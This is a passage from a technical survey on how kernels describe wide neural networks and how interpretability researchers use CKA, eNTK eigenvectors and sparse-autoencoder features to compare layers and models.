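The transformer results support the claim that scale carries information. Multiplying each coordinate by its gain is an invertible linear map, so it leaves CCA's score unchanged, but it raised linear CKA's accuracy at finding the matching layer from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. After the multiplication, linear CKA also showed that attention sublayers resemble each other more than they resemble feed-forward sublayers, a pattern that CCA cannot detect there. But if one folds the gains into the next weight matrix, the recorded activations are those from before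 the multiplication, so linear CKA's accuracy can depend on how one stores the weights.

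## Why theories of wide networks are written in kernels

Kornblith and colleagues had to argue that a comparison should ignore rotations of a hidden layer. For very wide networks, theorists can derive this from the independent random weights that training starts with. With such weights, each layer depends only on the kernel of the layer before it. This derivation covers untrained networks, and theorists have since worked to extend it to trained ones.

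### From random weights to kernels

Suppose a layer of N neurons has the representation matrix X, whose row for input i is xᵢ. A neuron in the next layer has weights w and no bias, and its total for input i is hᵢ = xᵢ·w/√N. Dividing by √N stops the totals from growing with the width. Let the weights be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Every total is then a linear combination of the same Gaussian weights, so the totals for all M inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean 0.

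A Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances. For inputs i and j, summing over all pairs of neurons a and k in the first layer,

E[hᵢhⱼ] = (1/N) Σ XᵢₐXⱼₖ E[wₐwₖ] = (1/N) Σ XᵢₐXⱼₐ = Kᵢⱼ,

because E[wₐwₖ] is 1 when a = k and 0 otherwise. The covariance is the kernel K = XXᵀ/N. The other neurons in the next layer have their own independent weights, so each is another draw from the same distribution. If two layers have the same kernel, random layers on top of them behave identically in distribution.

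In the three-input example, N is 2, so K has the rows (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). A random neuron in the next layer has independent totals for inputs 1 and 2, each with variance 0.5, and its total for input 3 is their sum. Rotating the activations doesn't change K or the distribution of these totals, but tripling the first neuron's activations raises the variance for input 1 from 0.5 to 4.5, so the next layer would respond far more strongly to input 1 than to input 2.

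*Deep kernel processes* (Aitchison, Yang and Ober, 2021) states this result for networks of any width. With other random weights, such as −1 or 1 chosen by coin flip, the result is only approximate. Each total is still a sum of many independent terms, so it approaches a Gaussian as the layer gets wider, as long as a few neurons don't dominate the sum. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) notes that the theory of wide networks depends only on the mean and variance of the starting weights, not on other features of their distribution.

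The derivation requires the weights to be independent of the activations they multiply. That is true before training, but training adjusts the weights in response to the activations, so the derivation no longer applies as it stands.

### The ReLU recursion

We get the next layer's kernel by applying the nonlinearity to the totals and averaging the products σ(hᵢ)σ(hⱼ) over neurons. The neurons are independent draws, so by the law of large numbers this average approaches its expected value as the layer gets wider. The expected value depends only on K, so in an infinitely wide random network, a fixed formula gives each layer's kernel from the previous one.

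Cho and Saul worked out the formula for ReLU in 2009. It is simplest in terms of the cosine c = Kᵢⱼ/√(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ), which becomes

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Two orthogonal inputs of equal length have c = 0. A random neuron's totals for them are two independent Gaussian numbers, which we can scale to variance 1. ReLU sets the negative half of each distribution to zero, which leaves a mean of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of 1/2. The expected product of the two activations is the product of their means, 1/(2π), and dividing by the mean square gives a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.318. The cosine is positive even though the inputs are orthogonal, because ReLU activations are never negative and their products cannot cancel out.

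Putting 0.318 into the formula gives a cosine of 0.494 after the second layer, and repeating this gives 0.605 after the third. The cosine approaches 1 as layers are added, so a very deep random ReLU network maps all inputs to nearly the same direction. The slope of the formula is (π − arccos c)/π, which lies between 0 and 1, so each layer keeps cosines in the same order but moves them closer together. If we treat the rows of X in the three-input example as inputs to a random ReLU network, one layer raises the cosine between inputs 1 and 2 from 0 to 0.318, and between inputs 1 and 3 from 0.707 to 0.755.

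At finite width, the kernel fluctuates around the value the formula gives, so K determines only the probabilities of the next kernel. Aitchison and colleagues point out that we can't compute the next kernel even from all the inner products between the totals. We need the individual totals, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Rotation isn't an exact symmetry of a ReLU layer for the same reason. This obstacle disappears only when we average over infinitely many random neurons.

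### Lazy and feature-learning limits

In an infinitely wide random network, the inputs and the architecture determine every layer's kernel before training starts. The network's outputs form a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews this limit and a related one for gradient descent. In the gradient descent limit, training the network amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity by comparing how the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights, and it stays fixed during training.

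Theorists call this the lazy regime, because the hidden layers hardly change while the network fits the data. It makes the mathematics tractable but rules out learned representations, which many researchers think explain why deep networks work so well. Whether an infinitely wide network is lazy depends on how its output scales with width. Suppose the output is

f = (1/(γ√N)) Σ wᵢσ(hᵢ),

where the sum runs over the neurons of the last hidden layer. If γ stays constant as N grows, the network becomes lazy. If γ grows in proportion to √N, so that γ = γ₀√N, the hidden layers keep learning at any width, and γ₀ controls how much.

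A rough calculation shows how γ affects the amount the kernel changes during training. Suppose training shifts every neuron's activation by δ, in whichever direction raises the output, and the outgoing weights have size about 1. With γ = 1, the N contributions of δ/√N add up to √N·δ. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, shifts of 0.01 are enough to change the output by 1, and the kernel hardly changes because it averages over neurons. With γ = √N, the contributions add up to only δ, so the neurons have to shift by about 1 however wide the layer is, which can change the kernel substantially.

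Theories of both limits use kernels, but in the lazy regime the kernel is an input to the theory, while in the feature-learning regime the theory has to predict it. Huang and Deng write that the frontier of theoretical work has moved from the lazy regime to feature learning, and that whether there is a sharp transition between the two depends on the model.

### Replacing features with random kernels

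Bayesian methods treat a network's weights as uncertain. They start with a prior distribution, such as independent Gaussian weights, and update it with the training data to get a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The exact posterior is usually too complicated to compute, so practitioners fit a simpler distribution to it, often a Gaussian centred on one setting of the weights.

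Permutation symmetry makes this approximation poor. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the network's function nor the prior probability of its weights, so every good setting has as many equally probable copies as there are orderings. A Gaussian centred on one copy misses the others. Aitchison and colleagues show that deep Gaussian processes have an even larger symmetry. These models resemble networks, but each layer's features are random functions drawn from a Gaussian process whose covariance depends on the layer before. When that covariance depends only on distances or inner products, rotating a hidden layer's features leaves the posterior unchanged. Reversing all their signs does too, so the true posterior mean of every hidden feature is zero, whereas standard approximations use non-zero means.

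Aitchison and colleagues avoid the problem by making the kernels the random variables. Reordered or rotated copies of a layer have the same kernel, so a complicated posterior over features becomes a simpler one over kernels.

Their construction uses the Wishart distribution. If we draw N Gaussian vectors with covariance V, multiply each by its own transpose and add up the resulting tables, the total has a Wishart distribution with scale V and N degrees of freedom. A deep Gaussian process does the same thing when it draws N Gaussian features and forms their kernel. We can therefore skip the features and draw each layer's kernel G directly from the previous one:

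G_ℓ ~ Wishart(K(G_{ℓ−1})/N, N).

Here K(·) is a fixed function, such as the ReLU recursion, that turns one kernel into another. K can also be a function of distance, because a kernel determines the distances between responses. Each layer applies K and then adds random variation. The average of G_ℓ is K(G_{ℓ−1}), and the variance of its entry for inputs i and j is (Kᵢⱼ² + KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ)/N, where N is the width. For two orthogonal inputs with Kᵢᵢ = Kⱼⱼ = 1, the entry's standard deviation is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. At infinite width the variation vanishes, so the model can no longer adapt its kernels to data.

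This model, the deep Wishart process, also exactly describes a neural network that alternates infinitely wide nonlinear layers with narrow linear ones. An ordinary finite ReLU network is a deep kernel process too, since the distribution of each kernel depends only on the previous kernel, but nobody can write that distribution as a formula.

Fitting the deep Wishart process to data proved difficult. The obvious approximation, another Wishart distribution, ties the variance to the mean once the width is fixed, so it can't represent a posterior that the data have narrowed. For their experiments, Aitchison and colleagues switched to the inverse Wishart distribution, with the same average K(G_{ℓ−1}) and a learned parameter δ that controls the variation. As δ grows, the model approaches the infinitely wide network with fixed kernels. However, the new model no longer corresponds exactly to a deep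 Gaussian process.

They compared the three models on nine prediction tasks from the UCI repository, a standard collection of datasets. Every model had two hidden layers and used the ReLU recursion. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the test data, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Deep Gaussian process | Infinite network, fixed kernels | Deep inverse Wishart process |
|---|---|---|---|
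| Boston | −3.44 | −2.46 | −2.40 |
| Concrete | −3.20 | −3.13 | −3.04 |
| Energy | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Kin8nm | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Naval | 2.80 | 5.74 | 5.95 |
| Power | −2.85 | −2.83 | −2.81 |
| Protein | −2.80 | −2.88 | −2.81 |
| Wine | −1.18 | −0.96 | −0.95 |
| Yacht | −2.45 | −0.77 | −0.64 |

The inverse Wishart model was best or tied for best on seven of the nine datasets, and within 0.01 of the best on the other two. With a squared-exponential kernel in place of ReLU, it was best or tied on six. It classified 97.7 per cent of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, against 96.5 per cent for both the infinite network and the deep Gaussian process. On CIFAR-10 it reached 50.5 per cent, against 47.4 and 46.8 per cent respectively. These image scores are low in absolute terms because the models had no convolutions and summarised the training set with only 100 reference points.

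The fixed-kernel network is a special case of the inverse Wishart model, so comparing the two is a fair way to measure what adaptable kernels add. They improve results slightly on most of the UCI tasks. The larger gaps to the deep Gaussian process are harder to interpret because the experiments left out a design inspired by skip connections, which earlier researchers had needed to make deep Gaussian processes work well on such data.

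Comparing a deep Gaussian process with the original deep Wishart process is a better test of working with kernels, since the two have equivalent priors. Ober, Anson and colleagues (2023), in *An Improved Variational Approximate Posterior for the Deep Wishart Process*, report that the first practical method for fitting the Wishart version, from 2021, beat the deep Gaussian process on only a few UCI datasets. They then allowed the approximate posterior to mix the rows and columns of its random matrices, and the Wishart version matched or beat the deep Gaussian process on every dataset they tested. Removing the symmetries therefore helped consistently only once the approximate posterior over kernels was flexible enough.

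### Following kernels through training

Most networks learn by gradient descent, so a theory of trained networks has to describe how the kernels change as the weights change. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) does this with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting parts with one typical part and the average effect of the rest. Here the typical part is a neuron, and the averages are kernels.

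For each hidden layer they define two kernels. Let hᵢ(t) be the vector of the layer's N totals for input i at training time t. The feature kernel is

Φᵢⱼ(t, s) = σ(hᵢ(t)) · σ(hⱼ(s))/N.

When t = s, this is the layer's ordinary kernel K. The gradient kernel compares how sensitive the output is to each neuron. With gᵢ = γ√N ∂fᵢ/∂hᵢ, the gradient of the output for input i with respect to the layer's totals, rescaled to stay a similar size at every width, it is

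Gᵢⱼ(t, s) = gᵢ(t) · gⱼ(s)/N.

Together these kernels determine how the outputs change. The weight from neuron a to neuron b affects the output in proportion to a's activation times the gradient at b. If we multiply these effects for inputs i and j and add up over all the weights between two layers, the sum splits into a product of two inner products, one of activations and one of gradients. Adding up over layers gives the neural tangent kernel, and the outputs follow

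dfᵢ/dt = Σⱼ [Σ_ℓ G^{ℓ+1}ᵢⱼ Φ^ℓᵢⱼ] Δⱼ,

where j runs over the training inputs and Δⱼ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to fⱼ. For squared error, Δⱼ is proportional to the target minus the output. The term for the output weights has G = 1, which leaves the last hidden layer's kernel times the errors. This is the update we derived earlier for a single linear output on fixed activations. The other terms come from training the hidden layers.

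To predict the kernels, Bordelon and Pehlevan split each neuron's total into two parts. One comes from the starting weights and, as in the derivation above, is Gaussian with the previous layer's feature kernel as its covariance. The other comes from what training has added to the weights. It is proportional to γ₀ and depends on the kernels, errors and gradients so far. Two further averages account for the same starting weights carrying activations forwards and gradients backwards. The kernels therefore determine the distribution of neurons, and averaging over that distribution gives the kernels. The algorithm starts with a guess for the kernels, samples neurons from the distribution they imply, computes new kernels from the sample, and repeats until the old and new kernels agree. When γ₀ is zero, the learned part vanishes and the kernels stay fixed, which is the lazy regime.

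In a two-layer linear network whose training inputs are orthogonal and of equal length, the equations can be solved exactly. The hidden kernel starts as the identity matrix and grows only along y, the vector of training labels. After training, its eigenvalue along y is √(1 + γ₀²‖y‖²), and its other eigenvalues are still 1. If y has length 1, the eigenvalue along y stays at 1 in the lazy limit, rises to about 1.41 when γ₀ = 1, and reaches about 3.16 when γ₀ = 3. Feature learning in this network therefore stretches the representation along y. This stretching changes the kernel, but it would not change a measure that ignores every invertible linear map.

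Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the general theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory matched the loss during training, the distribution of the neurons' totals before and after training, and the final kernels. They also compared predicted and measured kernels at different widths by the cosine between them, which is CKA without the centring. The two agreed almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. In narrower networks, the feature kernels differed most from the predictions in the later layers and the gradient kernels in the earlier ones, because random fluctuations build up as features pass forward through the network and gradients pass backward.

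Simpler approximations, including one that holds the kernels fixed, worked well when γ₀ was close to zero but failed when feature learning was strong. In a linear network with five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, only the full theory matched the actual course of training.

If the theory is right, wide enough networks with the same γ₀ should train in the same way even if their widths differ. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked this on convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels that learned to tell boats from planes. The loss and the last layer's kernel followed nearly the same course at both widths. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because it only doubled the width and used a task with two classes.

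Kernels can also describe the end of training. Suppose a network trains with squared error and weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, and multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, as in a ReLU network without biases. When training settles, the shrinking exactly balances the gradient. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the network's predictions are then those of kernel regression with its own final tangent kernel:

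f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K_T + λκI)⁻¹y.

Here K_T is the matrix of tangent kernel values for pairs of training inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between a new input x and each training input, and λ is the weight decay strength. The predictions have the same form as in the lazy regime, but the network has learned the kernel.

The method's derivation relies on heuristic techniques from physics, although at γ₀ = 1 it gives the same equations that Yang and Hu had obtained with a different method. It also assumes that the number of training examples P and the number of training steps T stay fixed as the width grows. Computing the kernels takes time proportional to P³T³, which is one reason the detailed tests used so few images. Simulating the theory takes less compute than training a real network only if the network's width is much larger than P times T.

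### What feature kernels leave out

RSA and CKA use only feature kernels, usually from a single moment in training. The output equation also includes the gradient kernels and the errors. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues therefore conclude that, in neuroscience, tracking feature kernels alone is not generally enough to predict how performance changes during learning.

Two networks can have the same feature kernel before training and still learn differently from the first step onwards. For example, two networks might have identical hidden activations, but with every outgoing weight set to 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Their feature kernels are the same, so CKA gives a score of 1. But the hidden layer of the second network has no effect on the output, so its gradient kernel is zero and the hidden weights don't change at the first training step. The networks also start with different outputs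 and therefore different errors.

The kernels a theory needs also depend on the learning rule. Some models of learning in the brain replace the true gradient with an approximation, for example by sending errors back through fixed random weights. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say the theory for these models needs a table that compares the true gradients with the approximate ones. Researchers can compute gradient kernels directly in an artificial network, but nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate them from brain recordings.

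Kernels are the natural description when a layer has so many neurons that only averages over them matter. Some solvable theories of learning use other variables. When a network with a few hidden neurons and very many random inputs learns to imitate another small network, theorists track the overlaps between the two networks' weight vectors. These overlaps have a row for each neuron of the learning network, so they keep information about individual neurons that a kernel discards.

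### Does infinite width add anything?

A theory of infinitely wide networks would be misleading if those networks could learn things that no practical network can. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that, for one class of models in the feature-learning regime, whatever an infinitely wide network can learn, some practical network can learn too.

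The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is a function of these with values between −1 and 1. The networks are fully connected, with a fixed number of layers, Gaussian priors on the weights and biases, and an output that averages over the last hidden layer. The nonlinearity must be bounded, must not change arbitrarily fast and must not be a polynomial. This allows tanh but excludes ReLU, which is unbounded. The networks learn by Bayesian sampling, in which each setting of the weights has a probability equal to its prior probability times a factor that shrinks as its training error grows.

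The theorem says that three conditions on a family of targets are equivalent, where "polynomial" means at most some fixed power of d:

- an infinitely wide network learns the targets from a polynomial number of examples;
- a network of polynomial width learns them from a polynomial number of examples;
- some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes them to a small error.

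The proof measures a target's complexity by the probability that random weights fit it. This probability shrinks roughly like e^(−Ns) as the width N grows, and Vaintrob and Hänni call s the reduced entropy. Each of the three conditions holds exactly when s is polynomial in d.

The proof uses the kernel's eigenvalues to get from an infinitely wide network to a small one. Because the activations lie between −1 and 1, the eigenvalues, suitably normalised, add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can exceed 0.01. In the few directions with large eigenvalues, the proof keeps the behaviour of a polynomial-sized sample of neurons. In all the other directions, it replaces what the neurons learned with new random noise from the prior, and shows that this hardly changes the output for any input. To get from a small network to a wide one, it copies each neuron many times with slight variations,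 which produces a wide network that computes nearly the same function.

In the lazy limit, a network's kernels are fixed in advance, which limits what it can learn efficiently. One example is a parity function, which indicates whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are −1. Small networks can compute parities, but lazy networks provably need more than polynomially many examples to learn them. A wide-network theory that lets its kernels adapt is therefore a better guide to what finite networks can learn.

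The theorem is a much weaker guide to how wide a network must be in practice. The exponents in its bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers. Even if the required width were only the number of inputs raised to the power of the depth, a network with 100 inputs and ten layers would need a width of 10²⁰ neurons. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are practical or that ordinary training algorithms find the Bayesian posterior. The result also concerns more than kernels, since their description of a trained layer includes a reweighting of the distribution of neurons as well as the layer's kernel.

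### Can interchangeable neurons form a circuit?

Wide-network theories treat the neurons of a layer as exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves all the probabilities the same. Given the kernels, each neuron is an independent draw from one distribution. Interpretability researchers, however, often explain a network by its circuits, which are groups of neurons with different functions, connected in a particular way. A natural objection is that independent draws from a single distribution could never form a circuit.

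But the distribution can contain different kinds of neuron. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute whether exactly one of two inputs, each 0 or 1, is equal to 1. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. In a wide version, each neuron is of either kind with probability one half, and the output is twice the layer's average activation. The neurons are exchangeable and independent, but the layer still implements the circuit. The copying step in Vaintrob and Hänni's proof does the same for any small network by replacing each neuron with a cluster of near-copies.

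The neurons are also independent only once we know which solution the network has learned. The same task has another solution, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Suppose training can end in either one. If we find a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), we can infer that the others probably belong to the first solution too, so the neurons are strongly dependent. Once we know the solution, we learn nothing more about the other neurons by finding one. They can still work together as a circuit because they all share that solution. Vaintrob and Hänni describe the infinite-width limit as a mixture of self-consistent solutions, which they call vacua, with independent neurons within each.

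This answers the objection in principle, but it requires many near-copies of each kind of neuron, and a real layer may contain a neuron that has no copies and still matters. It is also a better argument for wide-network theory than for kernels. In the circuit above, half the neurons respond only to the input (1, 0) and half only to (0, 1). Suppose instead that every neuron responds to both, with independent random strengths that have mean zero and the right variance. The very wide layer then has the same kernel as before, even though no neuron is specific to either input. The distribution of neurons differs between the two cases, and some wide-network theories do predict neurons with such specific responses, but the kernel doesn't capture this difference.

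Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suggest that the same invariance may explain representational drift in the brain, where neurons' responses keep changing although behaviour stays stable. In one model they discuss, individual neurons respond to particular places, and these preferences shift considerably over time. But the kernel, which measures how similar the whole population's responses to different places are, stays nearly constant. If behaviour depends only on those similarities, the drift is harmless.

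## What interpretability researchers do with kernels

Interpretability researchers compute kernels from trained networks, whereas theorists of wide networks try to predict them. Interpretability researchers use these kernels to see which layers resemble each other, to look for features a network has learned, and to compare different networks.

### Maps of similarity between layers

A network with 50 layers has 1,225 pairs of different layers. Researchers often compute CKA for every pair and draw the scores as a grid, with the layers in order along both axes and brighter cells for higher scores. Scores on the diagonal are always 1, because each layer is compared with itself. A bright square along the diagonal shows that several consecutive layers have similar kernels. The same kind of grid can compare two networks, with one network's layers along each axis.

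In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used these maps to see how image classifiers change as they get deeper or wider. They trained ResNets with up to 224 layers or up to ten times the usual width. ResNets are convolutional networks whose skip connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. Holding every activation in memory would have been impractical, so they averaged the parts of the CKA formula over batches of 256 test images.

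In small networks, the maps looked like checkerboards, because activations recorded just after a skip connection resemble each other more than they resemble activations inside a residual block. In larger networks, a big bright square appeared, usually in the later layers. Nguyen and colleagues called this the block structure. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on fewer images, so it depends on the network's size relative to its training data.

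The similarity between layers in the bright square came mostly from their first principal components. In these layers, the first component explained most of the variance, and CKA is then close to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Removing that component nearly erased the square. There was also some evidence that these layers do very little. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations hardly improved from one end of the square to the other, and removing blocks from the middle of the network reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers trained the same architecture from other random weights, the square reappeared, but its layers were very different from those in the first network's square.

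In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues drew the same kind of map for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The ResNets' maps showed separate early and late stages, while the transformers' maps were much more uniform, with early and late layers resembling each other. Across architectures, the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the ResNet's upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's last third did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

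They then tested why the transformers' layers were so similar to one another. When they trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Skip connections therefore seem to carry a representation through the network largely intact. They also found that the ResNet's early layers were most similar to the transformer's attention heads that attend to nearby patches, and that the similarity fell steadily for heads that attend to more distant ones.

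Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith returned to the still unexplained block structure in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They measured how strongly each test image activated the dominant component. Most images activated it weakly, but a few had activations orders of magnitude above the median. These few shared a simple feature, such as a blue background for one network and a white background for another with the same architecture. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white ones had much less effect.

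A few such images can dominate a kernel. If 10 out of 1,000 images have a response of size 50 along some direction and the other 990 have responses of size 1, the ten account for 96 per cent of the sum of squared responses. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10 per cent of images that most strongly activated the dominant component, the block structure disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. The original maps described the kernels correctly, but they did not show that dozens of layers represented most images in the same way.

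Researchers now draw these maps for language models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) uses one to argue that a new component, Engram, makes a model effectively deeper. Engram looks up stored vectors for short sequences of words, so that the early layers don't have to work out what familiar phrases refer to. The study compares a 27-billion-parameter model that has Engram with a baseline without it, using activations at the end of named entities. For each layer of the Engram model, it takes the five baseline layers with the highest CKA and averages their positions, weighted by their scores. By this measure, layer 5 of the Engram model corresponds to about layer 12 of the baseline. Predictions read from the early layers are also closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the baseline.

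The study concludes that Engram is functionally equivalent to added depth, but a CKA map can't show that. The map is evidence that layer 5 of one model groups these entities much as layer 12 of the other does, not that the two layers carry out the same computation or that one could replace the other.

A few dominant directions could also distort the maps of language models. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports bright blocks along the diagonal in thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that in some language models, one or two components explain 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, while others need hundreds. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, single activations reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The ResNet results make it reasonable to suspect that these outliers cause the blocks, but nobody seems to have shown that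 they do.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) guards against outliers by removing the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. This probably makes the scores more informative, but it gives up some of the invariance that motivated CKA. A rotation can change which coordinates have the highest variance, so the score can depend on the choice of axes.

### Kernel eigenvectors as candidate features

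A CKA map reduces each pair of kernels to one number. An eigenvector of a kernel is more detailed because it assigns a number to every input. If those numbers were large for pictures of dogs and near zero for everything else, the eigenvector would be a good candidate for a dog feature. Lin (2025) looks for features this way in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, using the neural tangent kernel instead of a hidden layer's XXᵀ.

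Let fᵢ(x) be output i for input x, and let W_μ run over all the weights and biases. The neural tangent kernel multiplies the two outputs' sensitivities to each weight and adds up the products:

K_ij(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂fᵢ(x)/∂W_μ)(∂fⱼ(x′)/∂W_μ).

The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, uses the derivatives at the end of training. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change the eNTK, because each derivative moves with its weight and the sum contains the same terms in a different order.

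For example, a network with one input, one output and hidden ReLU neurons can compute f(x) = Σ vₐReLU(wₐx). If x, x′ and every wₐ are positive, the derivative of f(x) with respect to wₐ is vₐx, and the derivative with respect to vₐ is wₐx. Neuron a then contributes (vₐ² + wₐ²)xx′ to the eNTK. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the total, but rescaling them can. If a neuron's weights are both 1, tripling the incoming weight and dividing the outgoing weight by three leaves the function the same but raises the neuron's contribution from 2xx′ to about 9.1xx′. So the eNTK of a ReLU network depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, just as a hidden layer's kernel does.

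Researchers use the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) because, in the lazy regime, kernel regression with the tangent kernel gives the function that the network learns. Most practical networks are not lazy, but kernel regression with the eNTK has approximated them well in some experiments. Nobody yet knows in general when this works. When it does, and a few of the kernel's eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the corresponding eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the network produces its outputs.

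Lin tested this on two small networks whose features researchers already knew. One is a toy model of superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The network receives 50 numbers, each counted as a feature, passes them through a hidden layer of 10 or 40 neurons, and is trained to reproduce them. Most of the numbers can be zero for any given input, and training penalizes errors on some features more than others.

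The eigenvalues dropped sharply at two points. One drop came after the fiftieth, matching the number of features, and the other separated the features the network could reconstruct from those it couldn't. The leading eigenvectors also matched individual features, but the quality of the match depended on how strongly Lin corrected for the features' unequal importance. At the full strength given by the theory, mainly the important features showed up. After trying a range of values, Lin got a nearly one-to-one match with all 50 features by weakening the correction to 0.3 of its full strength. Someone who didn't already know the features would have had no obvious reason to choose 0.3. The test was also fairly easy because each output neuron in this network stands for one feature, and the kernel has separate rows for each output.

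The other network learned addition modulo 29, in which 20 + 15 gives 6 because counting starts again at zero after 28. It had 512 hidden neurons and trained on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs of numbers. Networks like this one add two numbers a and b using waves such as cos(2πka/29), where k is a whole-number frequency. There are 14 distinct frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine for each input, which makes 56 features.

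The eNTK's eigenvalues fell sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. The first 56 eigenvectors contained the waves in a and b mixed together. To separate them, Lin rotated the eigenvectors so that their values changed as smoothly as possible from each number to the next, counting 0 as the number after 28. This step relies on knowing how the inputs are related, which researchers often don't know for real data.

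The first group was already there before training, so it can't be evidence of what the network learned. It arises because the first layer's part of the kernel contains the factor x·x′, which counts the positions where two inputs agree. The pairs (3, 5) and (3, 8) agree on the first number, so the factor is 1, while for (3, 5) and (4, 8) it is 0. Adding 1 to the first number in every pair doesn't change these agreements, and with random weights it leaves the rest of the kernel nearly unchanged. Waves are the natural eigenvectors of a kernel with this symmetry.

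The second group is better evidence of learning. Its eigenvectors approximately contain waves in a + b and a − b, and its eigenvalues jumped at about the ninetieth pass through the training data, when the network suddenly began to answer unseen problems correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The eigenvectors changed gradually, starting before the jump and continuing after it. The eNTK could therefore help detect such transitions as well as find features.

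These results are encouraging for small networks, but it's unclear how far they extend. Lin did not test transformers, and the method would take a lot of computation for a large language model. The flattened kernel has a row for each pair of input and output, so 500 inputs and 50 outputs give 25,000 rows. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 50 million rows for just 1,000 inputs.

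### Comparing features from sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers instead look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a particular city. If two language models have similar lists, findings about one are more likely to apply to the other.

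Let D be the table of learned directions, with one row per feature. The kernel DDᵀ contains the similarity between the directions of every pair of features. Lin notes that researchers commonly compute such similarities within one model and use them to draw maps in which related features lie close together. Comparing two models this way is harder because the rows of DDᵀ stand for features, and feature 7 in one model has no connection with feature 7 in the other.

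Suppose a model has features for dogs, wolves and invoices, in that order. The directions for dogs and wolves have inner product 0.8, and both are at right angles to the direction for invoices. The kernel has the rows (1, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another model has the same three features in the same arrangement, but lists invoices second and wolves third, so its kernel has the rows (1, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 1). CKA between the two kernels is only 0.48, but rises to 1 once we pair each feature with its counterpart. So with a kernel over features, we can compare the two models without aligning their neurons, but we still have to match their features.

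Researchers can pair the features of two models by running the same text through both and matching features that are active on the same words. Michael Lan and colleagues did this for several language models in 2024 and found significant similarities between the paired features, using measures including RSA. Such a result applies only to the features that were compared. If half of a model's features have no good counterpart and the researchers leave them out, the score can be high even though the two models' sets of features differ greatly. Comparing the score with that of random pairings shows whether the matched features are arranged alike, but not how many features the researchers left out.

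A kernel over inputs needs no pairing of features, just as CKA between two layers needs no pairing of neurons. Let Z be the table of feature activations, with one row per input and one column per feature. The rows and columns of ZZᵀ stand for inputs, which both models share. If the autoencoder reproduces the layer's activations exactly, then X = ZD, apart from a constant that centring removes, and the layer's own kernel is

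XXᵀ = Z(DDᵀ)Zᵀ.

In this equation, the kernel over inputs depends on which features each input activates and on how similar those features' directions are. If the directions were all at right angles to each other and had length 1, DDᵀ would be the identity matrix and ZZᵀ would equal XXᵀ, the kernel computed from the original activations. The autoencoder would then add nothing to the comparison.

Since only the inputs need to correspond, researchers can compare models that handle different kinds of data. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave 1,024 captions to the language model Qwen3-14B and the matching pictures to a vision model. They asked the language model to imagine each scene and averaged its activations over the text it generated. CKA with the vision model was 0.410, compared with 0.184 when they averaged activations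 over the prompt. This suggests that the language model's activations reflect what a scene looks like more closely while it writes about the scene than while it reads the prompt. The result doesn't show which features are responsible, so researchers would still have to examine and match the features to find out.

### Tracing where a language model came from

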